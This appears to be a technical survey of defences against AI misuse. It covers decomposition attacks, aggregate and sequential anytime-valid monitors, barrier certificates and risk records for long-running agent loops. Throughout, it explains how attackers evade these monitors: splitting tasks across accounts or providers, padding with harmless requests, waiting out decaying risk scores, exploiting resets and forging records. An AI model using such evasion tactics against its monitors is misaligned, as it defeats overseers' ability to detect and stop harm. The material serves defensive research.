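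The theorem covers a list of questions fixed in advance, but the attack that Glukhov and colleagues test can choose new questions after reading earlier replies. A stronger, history-conditional guarantee would cover this attack too. If ε limits the expected leakage for every belief that an attacker could reach from earlier replies, the chain rule bounds the total by kε without the extra terms. However, this guarantee is restrictive. In the example, someone who already knows the first number learns the digit from the second, so the safeguard would have to withhold at least one of the two harmless numbers from everybody.

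In the paper's 2024 version, Glukhov and colleagues calculate how much usefulness is lost under a simple safeguard based on randomised response. The safeguard returns the model's reply with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question. The average usefulness of the replies falls to t times its original value. If the largest expected leakage is 2 and the provider allows a total of 0.2 over ten questions, ε is 0.02 and t is 1%. Honest users would then get, on average, 99 blanks for every 100 questions to which the safeguard applies.

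A second theorem limits all safeguards, including any better ones that may exist. A user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is mostly outside the forbidden knowledge, or if the replies make an attacker more confident in permitted answers. A student whose subject overlaps with weapons research would therefore lose more than a poetry student. Providers also cannot list every forbidden question or know what attackers already believe, so the theory is more useful as a standard for judging safeguards than as a design for them.

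The 2024 version also tests the attack on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A small attacking model asked a larger model related questions while a filter checked the larger model's inputs and outputs. On biology questions, one attacking model gained more than twice as much information this way as with a standard jailbreak method. The filter flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the same model's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The 2025 version tests more models and filters, and the attack kept its advantage even when the target had undergone training to remove dangerous knowledge.

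*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) calculates that if each reply reveals I bits about a secret, an attacker needs at least log₂(1/e)/I questions to reduce the probability of error to e. At 0.01 bits per reply, reducing it to one in 1,000 requires about 1,000 questions. A provider could therefore limit total leakage by limiting questions, but only if it can tell which questions come from the same attacker.

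### Monitors that read more of the conversation

A provider can watch for harmful combinations of requests instead of withholding answers from everyone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) distinguishes direct harm, where a single message achieves something harmful, from decomposition, where only the requests together do. In a decomposition attack, the probability of harm is close to 0 given one message but approaches 1 given the whole conversation.

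Their benchmark includes 582 harmful conversations, in which a user splits a task into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. A language model wrote the agent's side of each conversation and the output of the agent's tools. The next table shows results for monitors that use Google's Gemma 4 model and may flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last column counts a monitor's first flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack.

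| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Attacks flagged | First flag in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The current action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The current action | 94% | 43% |
| The whole conversation | The intent of all tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Quotations selected from the whole conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 93% | 50% |

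Nine models judged the current action both with and without the whole conversation. All nine flagged a larger share of attacks when they read the whole conversation, and the gain ranged from six percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 60 for Mistral Small.

The gain in timing is less certain, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each column after seeing the results. With thresholds set beforehand on separate data, the monitor that used the whole conversation to judge the current action raised its first flag in the right period in only 21% of attacks. The monitor that read single messages stayed at 33%. Most badly timed flags were early, and 18 of the 21 that the researchers examined concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message. An early flag may still prevent harm, but it stops the agent before there is much evidence against the user.

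A monitor that reads single messages catches 78% of decomposition attacks, even though by definition no single request achieves the harmful goal, because the agent often does something plainly harmful along the way. The percentages also exclude 105 conversations in which the raters found no concretely harmful action, and these may include the purest cases of decomposition. The benchmark is therefore easier for a monitor than tasks whose steps are all harmless.

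Pramod and colleagues also made a version of each attack with unrelated requests mixed in. Each gap between two harmful steps had a 50% chance of getting one. With Gemma, the share of attacks flagged fell by only one to five percentage points. But a typical attack had seven steps, so this added only about three requests, and a patient attacker could add hundreds.

False alarms are a larger obstacle. If 100 of a million conversations are attacks, a monitor that detects 94% of attacks and has a 10% false alarm rate flags 94 attacks and about 100,000 innocent conversations. When false alarms were limited to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type tested with Gemma had no usable threshold.

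### Defences that carry risk from step to step

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) build a defence, ReDiR, into the agent itself. Before every action, ReDiR compresses the conversation so far into eight vectors and feeds them to the model that chooses the action. To train it, they first state a harmful task openly and record how the model refuses. They then teach an added component to make the model refuse in the same way when it sees the task only in pieces.

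They tested ReDiR on 365 harmful tasks spread over several turns and compared it with MAGE, an earlier defence that keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% | 29.4% | 5.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |

The training used 55 tasks, all involving files. On 295 tasks with other tools, such as databases and online shops, attacks on the three models succeeded at most 6.8% of the time.

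ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but by the rule of three, its true rate of false refusals on such tasks could be as high as 6%, which would be a nuisance in daily use. MAGE wrongly refused three of ten database tasks and two of ten terminal tasks. ReDiR's rate depends on details of its design. When Dai and colleagues used a smaller model to compress the conversation, one setting led to false refusals on 45% of harmless tasks.

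An attacker who knows about the defence might try to dilute the evidence with harmless requests. Dai and colleagues inserted up to eight such requests before the final step of each of 30 attacks, and the number that succeeded stayed at two or three. Successes rose from none to two or three among the ten attacks involving files and fell in the other groups, but the groups are so small that these changes may be due to chance. The inserted requests came from a fixed list, so the test does not show how often an attacker would succeed by searching for the most effective distraction.

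*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) uses a small separate model to update a record of risk at every step. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Only the sequence shows that confidential data is about to leak. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs that developed gradually like this, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. In a test with live agents, its safety rate was 72.9% and its task utility was 90.4%.

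Both defences depend on a continuous record of the agent's work, so they have almost nothing to accumulate if an attacker starts a new conversation for each piece of the task, as in DecompBench.

### Two campaigns that Anthropic reported

Attackers have already split work this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. According to Kothamasu and colleagues, the attackers divided the operation into phases and subtasks and carried them out over multiple interactions.

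Individual requests looked like routine technical work, and the attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Testing a network for weaknesses is a crime unless its owner has agreed, and the request can look the same either way. Only when Anthropic looked at the activity as a whole did it see one sustained operation against many unrelated organisations.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Any customer might ask for help with a program or a step-by-step solution to a problem, so the evidence of copying was the volume and repetition of the requests and the coordination between accounts. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes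 with these companies.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a cap of 1,000 would not have affected a typical account. Anthropic also described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated customer traffic. This is much like the mixed conversations in the benchmark, but on a far larger scale.

### Splitting across accounts and providers

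Kothamasu and colleagues discuss a proposed defence that keeps a record of each user's last k requests and checks whether they are harmful in combination. Suppose it flags a six-piece task once three of the pieces are in the same record. An attacker with three accounts can send two pieces from each and never be flagged. An attacker with one account can send k unrelated requests between pieces, so that earlier pieces drop out of the record.

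The same problem arises when one AI agent hands out work to others. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor watching each of these agents separately is no better able to detect the harmful task than one that reads single messages. They recommend watching the agent that hands out the work, because its record contains every request. A provider can do this only if it runs that agent, since an attacker who plans the work on their own computer keeps that record private.

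Attackers can also divide a task between providers. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that a weak model without safeguards can handle the openly harmful parts of a task while a stronger, well-protected model does the difficult but harmless parts. The stronger model's provider sees only ordinary requests. If these match what an innocent customer would send, no monitor limited to that provider's data can tell the attacker from the customer.

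Linking accounts helps, but it creates many more chances for false alarms. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one innocent pair in a billion looks like a coordinated attack by chance, the provider gets about 500 false leads. There are more than 300,000 times as many groups of three accounts as there are pairs. Shared payment details or synchronised activity can narrow the search, but a careful attacker will try to avoid both.

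Aggregate monitoring also reduces the privacy of innocent users. To add up risk over time, a provider must keep records of what people ask and know which records belong to the same person. Apple says it discards the link between a user's reports so that nobody can add them up, but a misuse monitor needs that link. Monitoring across providers would require competing companies to share information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

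Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism and warn against using their detection results to justify letting monitors control real traffic. In one test, they changed harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, all before that step. In a real service, such flags could interrupt users or send their conversations to human reviewers even though the agent was about to refuse.

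Providers can reduce the intrusion by storing a short risk record instead of full conversations, but a reviewer then has less evidence for clearing someone flagged by mistake. They can also require proof of identity for access to the most dangerous capabilities, which makes extra accounts harder to obtain and doesn't require anyone to read more conversations. But users would lose their anonymity, and an attacker could still send some of the requests to a provider that doesn't ask for identification.

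## Monitors that test an agent at every step

Testing an agent at every step of a long task gives a monitor many chances to detect an attack, but also many chances to interrupt harmless work. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-step run is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The defender could demand stronger evidence at each step. By the union bound, flagging only 0.1% of harmless steps keeps the false alarm rate for a 50-step run at 5% or less, but the monitor then misses more attacks. If suspicion scores follow a normal distribution and an attack raises them by two standard deviations, the monitor catches 14% of attack steps, compared with 64% if it flagged 5% of harmless steps. An attacker can also spread the work so that no single step looks very suspicious. To set the threshold, the defender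 has to know the number of steps in advance.

Anytime-valid tests avoid much of this trade-off. They combine the evidence from all steps into one number and compare it with a threshold that stays valid however long the run lasts.

### Evidence as a bet

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor as a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and, at every step, bets all of it against the claim that the run is harmless. The bets must be fair, which means that if the run is harmless, the bettor's expected wealth after the next step is at most the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale, and it can rise in a particular run but not on average.

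Suppose a classifier flags 10% of steps in harmless runs and 40% of steps in attacks, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. A flag is four times as likely in an attack, so each flag multiplies the bettor's wealth by 4. Each step without a flag multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. In a harmless run, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Step | Flag | Multiplier | Wealth after the step |
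|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 | 1.78 |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | yes | 4 | 28.4 |

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for a supermartingale W that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Stopping cannot raise the expected wealth above 1. If the bettor reaches 1/α with probability p, the expected wealth is at least p/α, so p is at most α.

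With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and the monitor in the example raises an alarm at step 5. At most 5% of harmless runs ever trigger an alarm, however long they last. In an attack, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.31 per step, so the monitor typically needs about ten steps to reach the threshold.

An attacker can delay the alarm by behaving well at first, because the bettor loses money while the run is harmless. After 50 harmless steps, the wealth is typically about 0.00001, and an attack that starts then can continue for about 46 steps before the alarm. The defender can shorten this delay by dividing the initial wealth among 100 bettors who each start at a different step. Their combined wealth is still a supermartingale, so the threshold of 20 remains valid. The bettor who starts when the attack does needs about 24 steps to turn 0.01 into 20.

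The bets also have to suit the attack. If the attacker keeps the share of flagged steps at 20%, twice the normal rate, the wealth in the example shrinks on average, and the monitor will usually miss the attack. A bettor whose bets are designed for a rate of 20% would reach the threshold after about 67 steps. Kurečka and colleagues therefore average the wealth of many bettors with different strategies. They prove that the logarithm of this average falls behind the logarithm of the best bettor's wealth by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

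### E-valuator

How often harmless runs produce suspicious scores is rarely known in practice. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) presents a method that learns this from past runs. The method works with any verifier, a model that scores an agent's progress after each action. It aims to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer while limiting how often the monitor stops runs that would have succeeded.

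After t steps with scores S₁ to S_t, the evidence against the run is the ratio

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t),

where p₀ is the probability density of these scores in unsuccessful runs and p₁ their density in successful ones. In a successful run, the expected next value of M_t equals its current value, as in the invented example. No other valid evidence grows faster on average in unsuccessful runs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

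The two densities are unknown, so E-valuator trains a classifier at each step to estimate the probability g that the run will succeed. By Bayes' rule, if a share π of past runs succeeded, the ratio is approximately

(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance, the evidence is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

An estimated ratio may rise on average even in successful runs, and Ville's inequality then no longer applies. E-valuator therefore calibrates the threshold on a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest value the evidence reached in each run, which accounts for all steps at once, and picks a threshold that only a few of these maxima exceed. To limit false alarms to α overall, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a rate of 0.9α and accept a probability of 0.1α that an unlucky calibration set leads to a higher rate. At α = 5%, this requires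 at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

The tests of the method covered three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of other questions, with two agents that use tools and one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4. The main tests used 20% of the data for calibration, and each test was repeated with 50 random splits. The next table shows the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, at a permitted false alarm rate of 40%.

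| Method | False alarms | Unsuccessful runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the permitted rate on all six datasets and detected at least as many unsuccessful runs as any other method that stayed within it. Stopping unpromising runs early also saved some computation. On one set of mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

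A fourth alternative first corrected the verifier's scores so that, for example, runs with a score of 0.3 succeeded 30% of the time. This did not control false alarms either. Sadhuka and colleagues explain why with an example: 99% of runs get a score of 0.005, 1% get 0.5, and both scores are accurate. Out of 10,000 runs, about 50 in each group succeed. A monitor that stops every run with a score below 0.01 therefore stops about half of all successful runs, even though each run it stops had only a 0.5% chance of success.

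A false alarm rate of 31% may be acceptable when the goal is to save computation, but it would be far too high for a security monitor. The experiments also included no attackers. The agents failed because the questions were hard, and the verifier's scores reflected ordinary mistakes.

### Is a single threshold enough?

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor of their own. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold calibrated on past runs. On mathematics problems, it detected about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator and did so earlier, after about half of the solution on average. With Ville's threshold instead of a calibrated one, E-valuator exceeded permitted false alarm rates of 5% and 10% on the solutions of Mistral-7B, an older open model.

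Sadhuka and colleagues had tested nearly the same simple monitor and found it much weaker. The two studies used different verifiers, which may explain the disagreement. For HotpotQA, the verifier wrote its estimate as a number in text. If it often wrote the same few numbers, no threshold could have come close to the permitted 40%.

Verifier quality made a large difference in both of Schirmer and colleagues' safety tests. On a dataset the verifier had been specially trained for, the monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, a general-purpose safety classifier supplied the scores, and every monitor detected less than 80% of the harmful outputs. Both datasets were recordings, so nobody could adapt to the monitor.

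### A model that must earn permission to answer

All these monitors treat a run as harmless until there is evidence that it isn't. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its example is a hypothetical hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a medical model's released answers to fail an automatic check. The hospital cannot rely on a good long-run average, because an early cluster of failures would already break the contract.

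The method gives each answer a confidence score and considers 15 possible cut-offs. For each cut-off, it keeps a running bet against the claim that at least 5% of the answers above it fail the check. At the largest bet allowed, the bet's wealth rises by 2.6% after an answer passes and halves after one fails, so a failure cancels about 27 successes. The system releases no answers until the wealth for some cut-off reaches a required level, then uses the most permissive cut-off that has reached it. To have less than a 5% chance of wrongly approving any cut-off, the method needs a wealth of about 490, which takes at least 239 successes even with no failures. This requirement rises each time the method restarts, following the shrinking schedule from the first section.

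Ville's inequality now limits the dangerous error of approving an unsafe cut-off. In tests on eight sets of specialist questions, the method never broke the limit in 480 streams of answers. It also never did so in 160 streams that Khosravi and Huo ordered to be as difficult as possible. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, which guarantees only a long-run average, broke the limit at some point in 135 of those 160.

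Khosravi and Huo conclude that, of ten methods, only theirs kept to the limit in every setting without refusing to act. However, in their results for the difficult orders, it released no answers in nine of the 16 settings. A method that releases no answers cannot break the limit, so those nine settings show that it is cautious but don't show that it is useful.

The proof also assumes that an approved cut-off does not suddenly become much riskier, but an attacker could break this assumption by waiting for approval before doing anything suspicious. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out such an attacker. Singh also proves that continued monitoring that can permanently withdraw approval limits the total excess harm over N steps to about the order of √N.

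### Why missed attacks have no such limit

To limit false alarms, the defender needs only a description of harmless runs, which it can observe, but limiting missed attacks requires a description of attacks, which the attacker chooses. Ville's inequality does not by itself guarantee detection. As Kurečka and colleagues point out, a bettor who always gets exactly the stake back makes fair bets but will never detect anything.

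A defender who has recorded attacks can limit how often a monitor misses similar ones. Sadhuka and colleagues mention that swapping the two hypotheses in E-valuator would do this. Schirmer and colleagues instead calibrated their threshold on wrong solutions, so that at most a chosen share would go unnoticed. The limit held on new solutions of the same kind, but false alarms increased. This limit is an average-case guarantee over a collection of known failures, similar to the success rates measured on fixed sets of prompt injections.

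### When the inputs change

The limit on false alarms can also fail because it depends on calibration with past data. In the invented example, suppose new customers with unusual but harmless tasks raise the share of flagged steps from 10% to 25%. The bettor's wealth then tends to grow in harmless runs and typically reaches 20 after about 70 steps. An attacker could cause the same problem, for example by feeding an agent odd but harmless documents until its operators ignore the alarms.

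*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a server's answers for signs that someone is using them to smuggle out a model's weights. The defender calibrates the monitor on answers from a period when they trust the server. The paper acknowledges that a change in the prompts, or an adversary who chooses them adaptively, can break the assumption behind the monitor's guarantee.

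*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) replayed two sequential detectors on 405 clean streams from models that kept adapting to their inputs while monitoring themselves. Both detectors raised false alarms on every stream, even with a threshold of 100,000. They assumed that the order of the data carried no information, which was not true of these streams.

Robust monitors published in October 2026 replace the assumption of unchanged data with weaker ones. Kurečka and colleagues assume only that the probabilities for the next step lie within a stated range, whatever the history. The bets must then be fair for every probability in the range. If each step of a harmless run may have up to a 20% chance of being flagged, the bettor in the example can multiply the wealth by 2 after a flag and by 0.75 otherwise. Even if an adversary varies this chance within the range, at most 5% of harmless runs will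 trigger an alarm. But detecting an attack with 40% of its steps flagged takes about 29 steps instead of ten, and the monitor cannot distinguish an attack that stays within the range from permitted behaviour.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such ranges, for any valid monitor there is a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early in every run. How early the alarm comes depends on the information used to place the bets. In one simulation, an agent walks along a line of 13 cells while wind pushes it to the right more than its model allows. If the wind were known in advance, a betting monitor would need about 130 steps on average to raise the alarm. A monitor that learned separate probabilities for each cell and action needed about 2,100, while one that used the agent's coordinates needed about 350, because the wind was the same everywhere.

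A range of probabilities for each step cannot describe an attacker who forges a few records completely and leaves the rest alone. To cover even one forged record, the range would have to allow forgery at every step, so no test could detect anything. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead counts forged records in total. It studies public leaderboards, where people compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one.

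Their bettor bets that model A is better than model B, with a cap on the size of the bet. Suppose each vote for A multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and each vote for B multiplies it by 0.75. A forged vote can then raise the wealth by a factor of at most 1.25. A wealth of 20,000 is 1,000 times the threshold of 20, and 30 forged votes could not account for that difference. This supports the claim that A has had an advantage over B unless more than 30 votes are forged. If the attacker can see real votes and then reverse them, the claim withstands only 13 reversals, because each one removes a vote for B as well as adding one for A.

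The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every published figure and forges all the votes in one burst. On 1.8 million real votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, the ranking of clearly different models withstood about 2,000 forged votes. When the leaderboard compared all pairs at once, some models were too close for any such guarantee.

The same calculation would give a threshold that protects an agent's monitor against forged log entries. In the invented example, each forged flag multiplies the wealth by 4, so tolerating three forged flags requires a threshold of 1,280. The monitor would then typically take about 23 steps to detect a real attack.

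### Using the same inequality to limit harm

So far, the supermartingale has measured evidence. If it measures danger instead, Ville's inequality limits the probability of harm. Engineers call such a measure a barrier certificate. It is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises in expectation from one step to the next. If the system starts in state x₀, then

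P(the system ever becomes unsafe) ≤ B(x₀).

Suppose a robot moves along a 100-metre line with a charging dock at 0 and a cliff edge at 100. Each step takes it one metre towards the dock or the edge with equal probability, and it stops for good if it reaches the dock. The function B = position/100 is 1 at the edge and does not rise on average. A robot that starts five metres from the dock therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching the edge, however long it runs.

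If B can rise by an average of up to c per step, the bound over N steps becomes

P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cN.

The proof uses the sum of B and c times the number of steps left. Each step raises B by at most c on average and lowers the second term by c, so the sum is a supermartingale. It starts at B(x₀) + cN and is at least 1 whenever the system is unsafe, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that the system becomes unsafe within N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN.

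If a slight slope makes the robot step towards the edge 51% of the time, B rises by up to 0.0002 per step. The bound is then 7% after 100 steps and 25% after 1,000, and it exceeds 100% after 5,000. The bound grows linearly, like the simple sum Nε, but with c in place of ε.

A better function can remove the growth. Let r = 0.49/0.51 and

B(x) = (1 − r^x)/(1 − r^100).

This function is also 1 at the edge, and its average change on the slope is zero. It gives a cumulative bound of 18.5% for any run length N. The bound also holds against an adversary who tilts the ground after watching every step, as long as the chance of a step towards the edge never exceeds 51%. The condition on B is then a history-conditional guarantee.

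Finding such a function is much harder for a real robot, because no single probability can describe its behaviour. Developers often train a neural network to serve as B, but the network may violate the condition in situations missing from its training data.

### Checking a certificate while the robot moves

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test this condition during operation. After each step, their monitor calculates the change in B and multiplies its evidence by

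1 + λ × (change in B).

The monitor sets the size of the bet, λ, from earlier changes, and keeps it small enough that the evidence cannot become negative. If B never rises in expectation, the evidence is a supermartingale, and raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α gives a false alarm rate of at most α. The monitor needs no model of the robot and no calibration data, because the condition it tests comes from the certificate.

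A simpler monitor, also valid, would raise an alarm when B reaches 1/α times its starting value. Cao and colleagues' monitor stops betting when recent changes in B add up to a fall, so it loses less evidence during quiet periods. In simulations of up to 400 steps with α = 5%, both monitors kept false alarms within this limit when the certificate was valid. When a disturbance was added that made one certificate invalid, Cao and colleagues' monitor raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the simpler monitor.

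In another simulation, a robot arm performed three household tasks under six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, it left the safe area in 40 runs with Ville's threshold at α = 10%, and in 19 with a threshold that was lower early in the run. The lower threshold raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%, but no fault-free run triggered an alarm.

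In some of the remaining cases, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. The limit on false alarms holds in these runs too, but it puts no bound on how long a monitor can take to react. Stopping the arm also did not help it finish more tasks; it completed 12 of the 180 without the monitor and ten with it. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the arm's control policy, it completed 101 and left the safe area once.

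An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits the observed behaviour, not that an accident is coming. In one simulated system, 47% of runs triggered an alarm although none ever became unsafe. A run can also become unsafe under a valid certificate, which only limits how often this happens.

Cao and colleagues reset the evidence at the start of each episode, so the 5% limit applies to each episode separately. Over 50 independent harmless episodes, the chance of a false alarm can again reach 92%. They suggest dividing the permitted error between episodes, for example by giving each episode half the previous one's share. With a total of 5%, the threshold for the tenth episode would then be 20,480, and the monitor would need much more evidence to detect a late attack.

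Resets also help an attacker who can spread an attack over several episodes. If the evidence reaches 10 in each of three episodes, it never gets to the threshold of 20, but it would have reached 1,000 if the monitor had carried it over. Risk scores that decay over time similarly help a patient attacker.

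## An agent loop whose risk record never resets

Resets matter most for agents that run unattended for a long time. A person gives such an agent one goal, and the agent works towards it in a loop. In each iteration, it looks for work in places such as issue trackers and message feeds, does it with software tools, checks the result, saves notes to its memory and decides whether to continue. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu and colleagues observe that the usual safeguards reset after every iteration, although the agent's memory and the effects of its actions carry over. Their alternative, LoopHarness, keeps a risk record and a budget of suspect actions for the whole run.

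### What a monitor cannot tell apart

Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the same invoice later turns up again. A safeguard that checks each payment separately finds a genuine invoice, an approved supplier and the right amount, so the agent pays twice. Only a record of completed work would reveal the duplicate. An attacker can also resubmit a rejected task in different words until the agent accepts it, or plant a note in the agent's memory that the agent later treats as official policy.

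Wu and colleagues prove that a more capable monitor does not help if it lacks the right information. Let V_i be everything the monitor receives in iteration i, including the task, the tool outputs, the permissions and any notes recalled from memory. Whether it raises an alarm in that iteration depends only on V_i. Now suppose the whole sequence V₁, …, V_N has the same joint distribution in an attack as in a harmless run. The same function of the same distribution gives the same probability, so

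P(any alarm in N iterations | attack) = P(any alarm in N iterations | harmless run).

A monitor that detects 95% of these attacks must therefore also flag 95% of the harmless runs. If the two distributions are close but not identical, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate, but only slightly. For example, if no event's probability differs between them by more than five percentage points, the gap between the two rates is at most five points.

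In one of the paper's attacks, the agent rejects a task that later returns with an authorisation. The authorisation is older than the rejection, so it does not overrule it. In the harmless version, the operator issued the authorisation after the rejection. A monitor with no record of the rejection lacks the information needed to distinguish the two cases, but comparing the dates of the authorisation and the rejection separates them perfectly.

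The proof makes the strong assumption that attacks look like harmless runs to the monitor. Resetting the monitor does not guarantee this, because notes recalled from memory may reveal the attack. If the observations are equally likely in attacks and harmless runs, keeping them for longer does not help distinguish the two. The monitor then needs additional information before the agent acts, because detecting an irreversible action afterwards does not prevent it.

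### Waiting for the risk score to fade

A defender might carry a risk score from one iteration to the next and let it fade, so that old suspicions do not restrict the agent forever. Let r_i be the new evidence in iteration i, on a scale where higher means more suspicious, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1. The retained score is

R_i = max(r_i, γ × R_{i−1}),

and the agent may not carry out risky tasks while the score is at or above a threshold θ.

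In the main example of Wu and colleagues, an attacker causes evidence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and γ is 0.7. The score falls to 0.56 after one iteration without new evidence, which keeps the gate closed, and to 0.392 after two, which opens it. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded when the risky task arrived after different waiting times, with 200 attacks for each waiting time.

| Quiet iterations before the task | Decaying score | Success if the score resets | Success if it decays | Success if it is permanent |
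|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.392 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.193 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

In general, evidence of size ρ keeps the gate closed until the first whole number of quiet iterations greater than

ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ).

Slower decay lengthens the wait. The attacker in the example has to wait 47 iterations with γ = 0.99 and 470 with γ = 0.999. But the wait does not depend on how long the loop runs, so even 470 iterations is a small delay in a run of a million. Decay can also delay the attacker no longer than a full reset would. Evidence of 0.7 falls to 0.49 after a single quiet iteration, and the gate reopens.

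Current monitors discount or drop old evidence. DreamGuard tracks long-term risk with a moving average that gives older scores less and less weight, and combines this with an average over a recent window. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a monitor that counts recent high-risk events in a session and drops them after a configurable time, 300 seconds in its benchmark setting. An attacker who knows that setting can wait five minutes for this count to clear, although the monitor's other checks still apply.

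LoopHarness lets the suspicion score decay at first but stops the decay for the rest of the run once a clear rule violation occurs. Such violations include a forged origin, a rejected task that returns without new authorisation, and tampering with the agent's memory. A high score alone does not stop the decay. The score also does not rise merely because an action has a large impact or a reviewer is unsure about it. If it did, ordinary work such as an authorised deletion would gradually disable the agent.

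An attacker can exploit this distinction by raising suspicion without breaking any of the listed rules. The score still decays in that case, so the attacker can wait for it to fall, as before. Wu and colleagues call avoiding such violations the attacker's main lever against the permanent record.

An attacker might also try to edit the record. LoopHarness therefore gives each memory entry a code calculated from the entry, the previous entry's code and a secret key, so an altered entry no longer matches its code. Checkpoints protect the risk score and the count of suspect actions in the same way. If the system restores an earlier version of the memory, it keeps the current score and count.

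### A limit that does not grow with the run

The permanent score limits how often a risky task gets another chance, and a separate budget, B, limits the damage. LoopHarness counts an irreversible action, such as a payment or a sent email, against this budget if the action breaks the authorisation rules or comes with evidence of an attack. Approved actions without such evidence don't count, so the agent can do any amount of ordinary work. When the count reaches B, the loop stops and refers the matter to the operator.

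Some unauthorised actions break a rule that software can check. They might lack a valid permission token, fall outside the declared scope, come from a source without authority, or not be covered by the goal. Each one adds at least 1 to the count. LoopHarness checks the count after every work item, and at most m irreversible actions can happen between checks. If the count was at most B − 1 at the last check that let the loop continue, at most m more actions can follow before the next check stops it. The number of these actions is therefore at most

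B + m − 1,

whatever the attacker does.

Other unauthorised actions satisfy every rule but are still not what the operator wanted. To catch these, LoopHarness relies on a reviewer, which combines fixed checks with a language model. Assume that whenever an iteration contains such an action, the reviewer stops the loop with a probability of at least δ, whatever happened before. The number of such iterations, including the one that ends the run, then has an average of at most 1/δ, just as a coin that lands heads with probability δ needs an average of 1/δ tosses to show its first head. Each of these iterations contains at most m irreversible actions, so the expected number is at most m/δ. Together, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

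B + m − 1 + m/δ.

With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the rules allow at most four actions and the reviewer lets through at most four on average. The total therefore averages at most eight, whether the loop runs for a hundred iterations or a million. For a loop of four iterations, the formula gives no tighter limit, because two actions per iteration already cap the total at eight.

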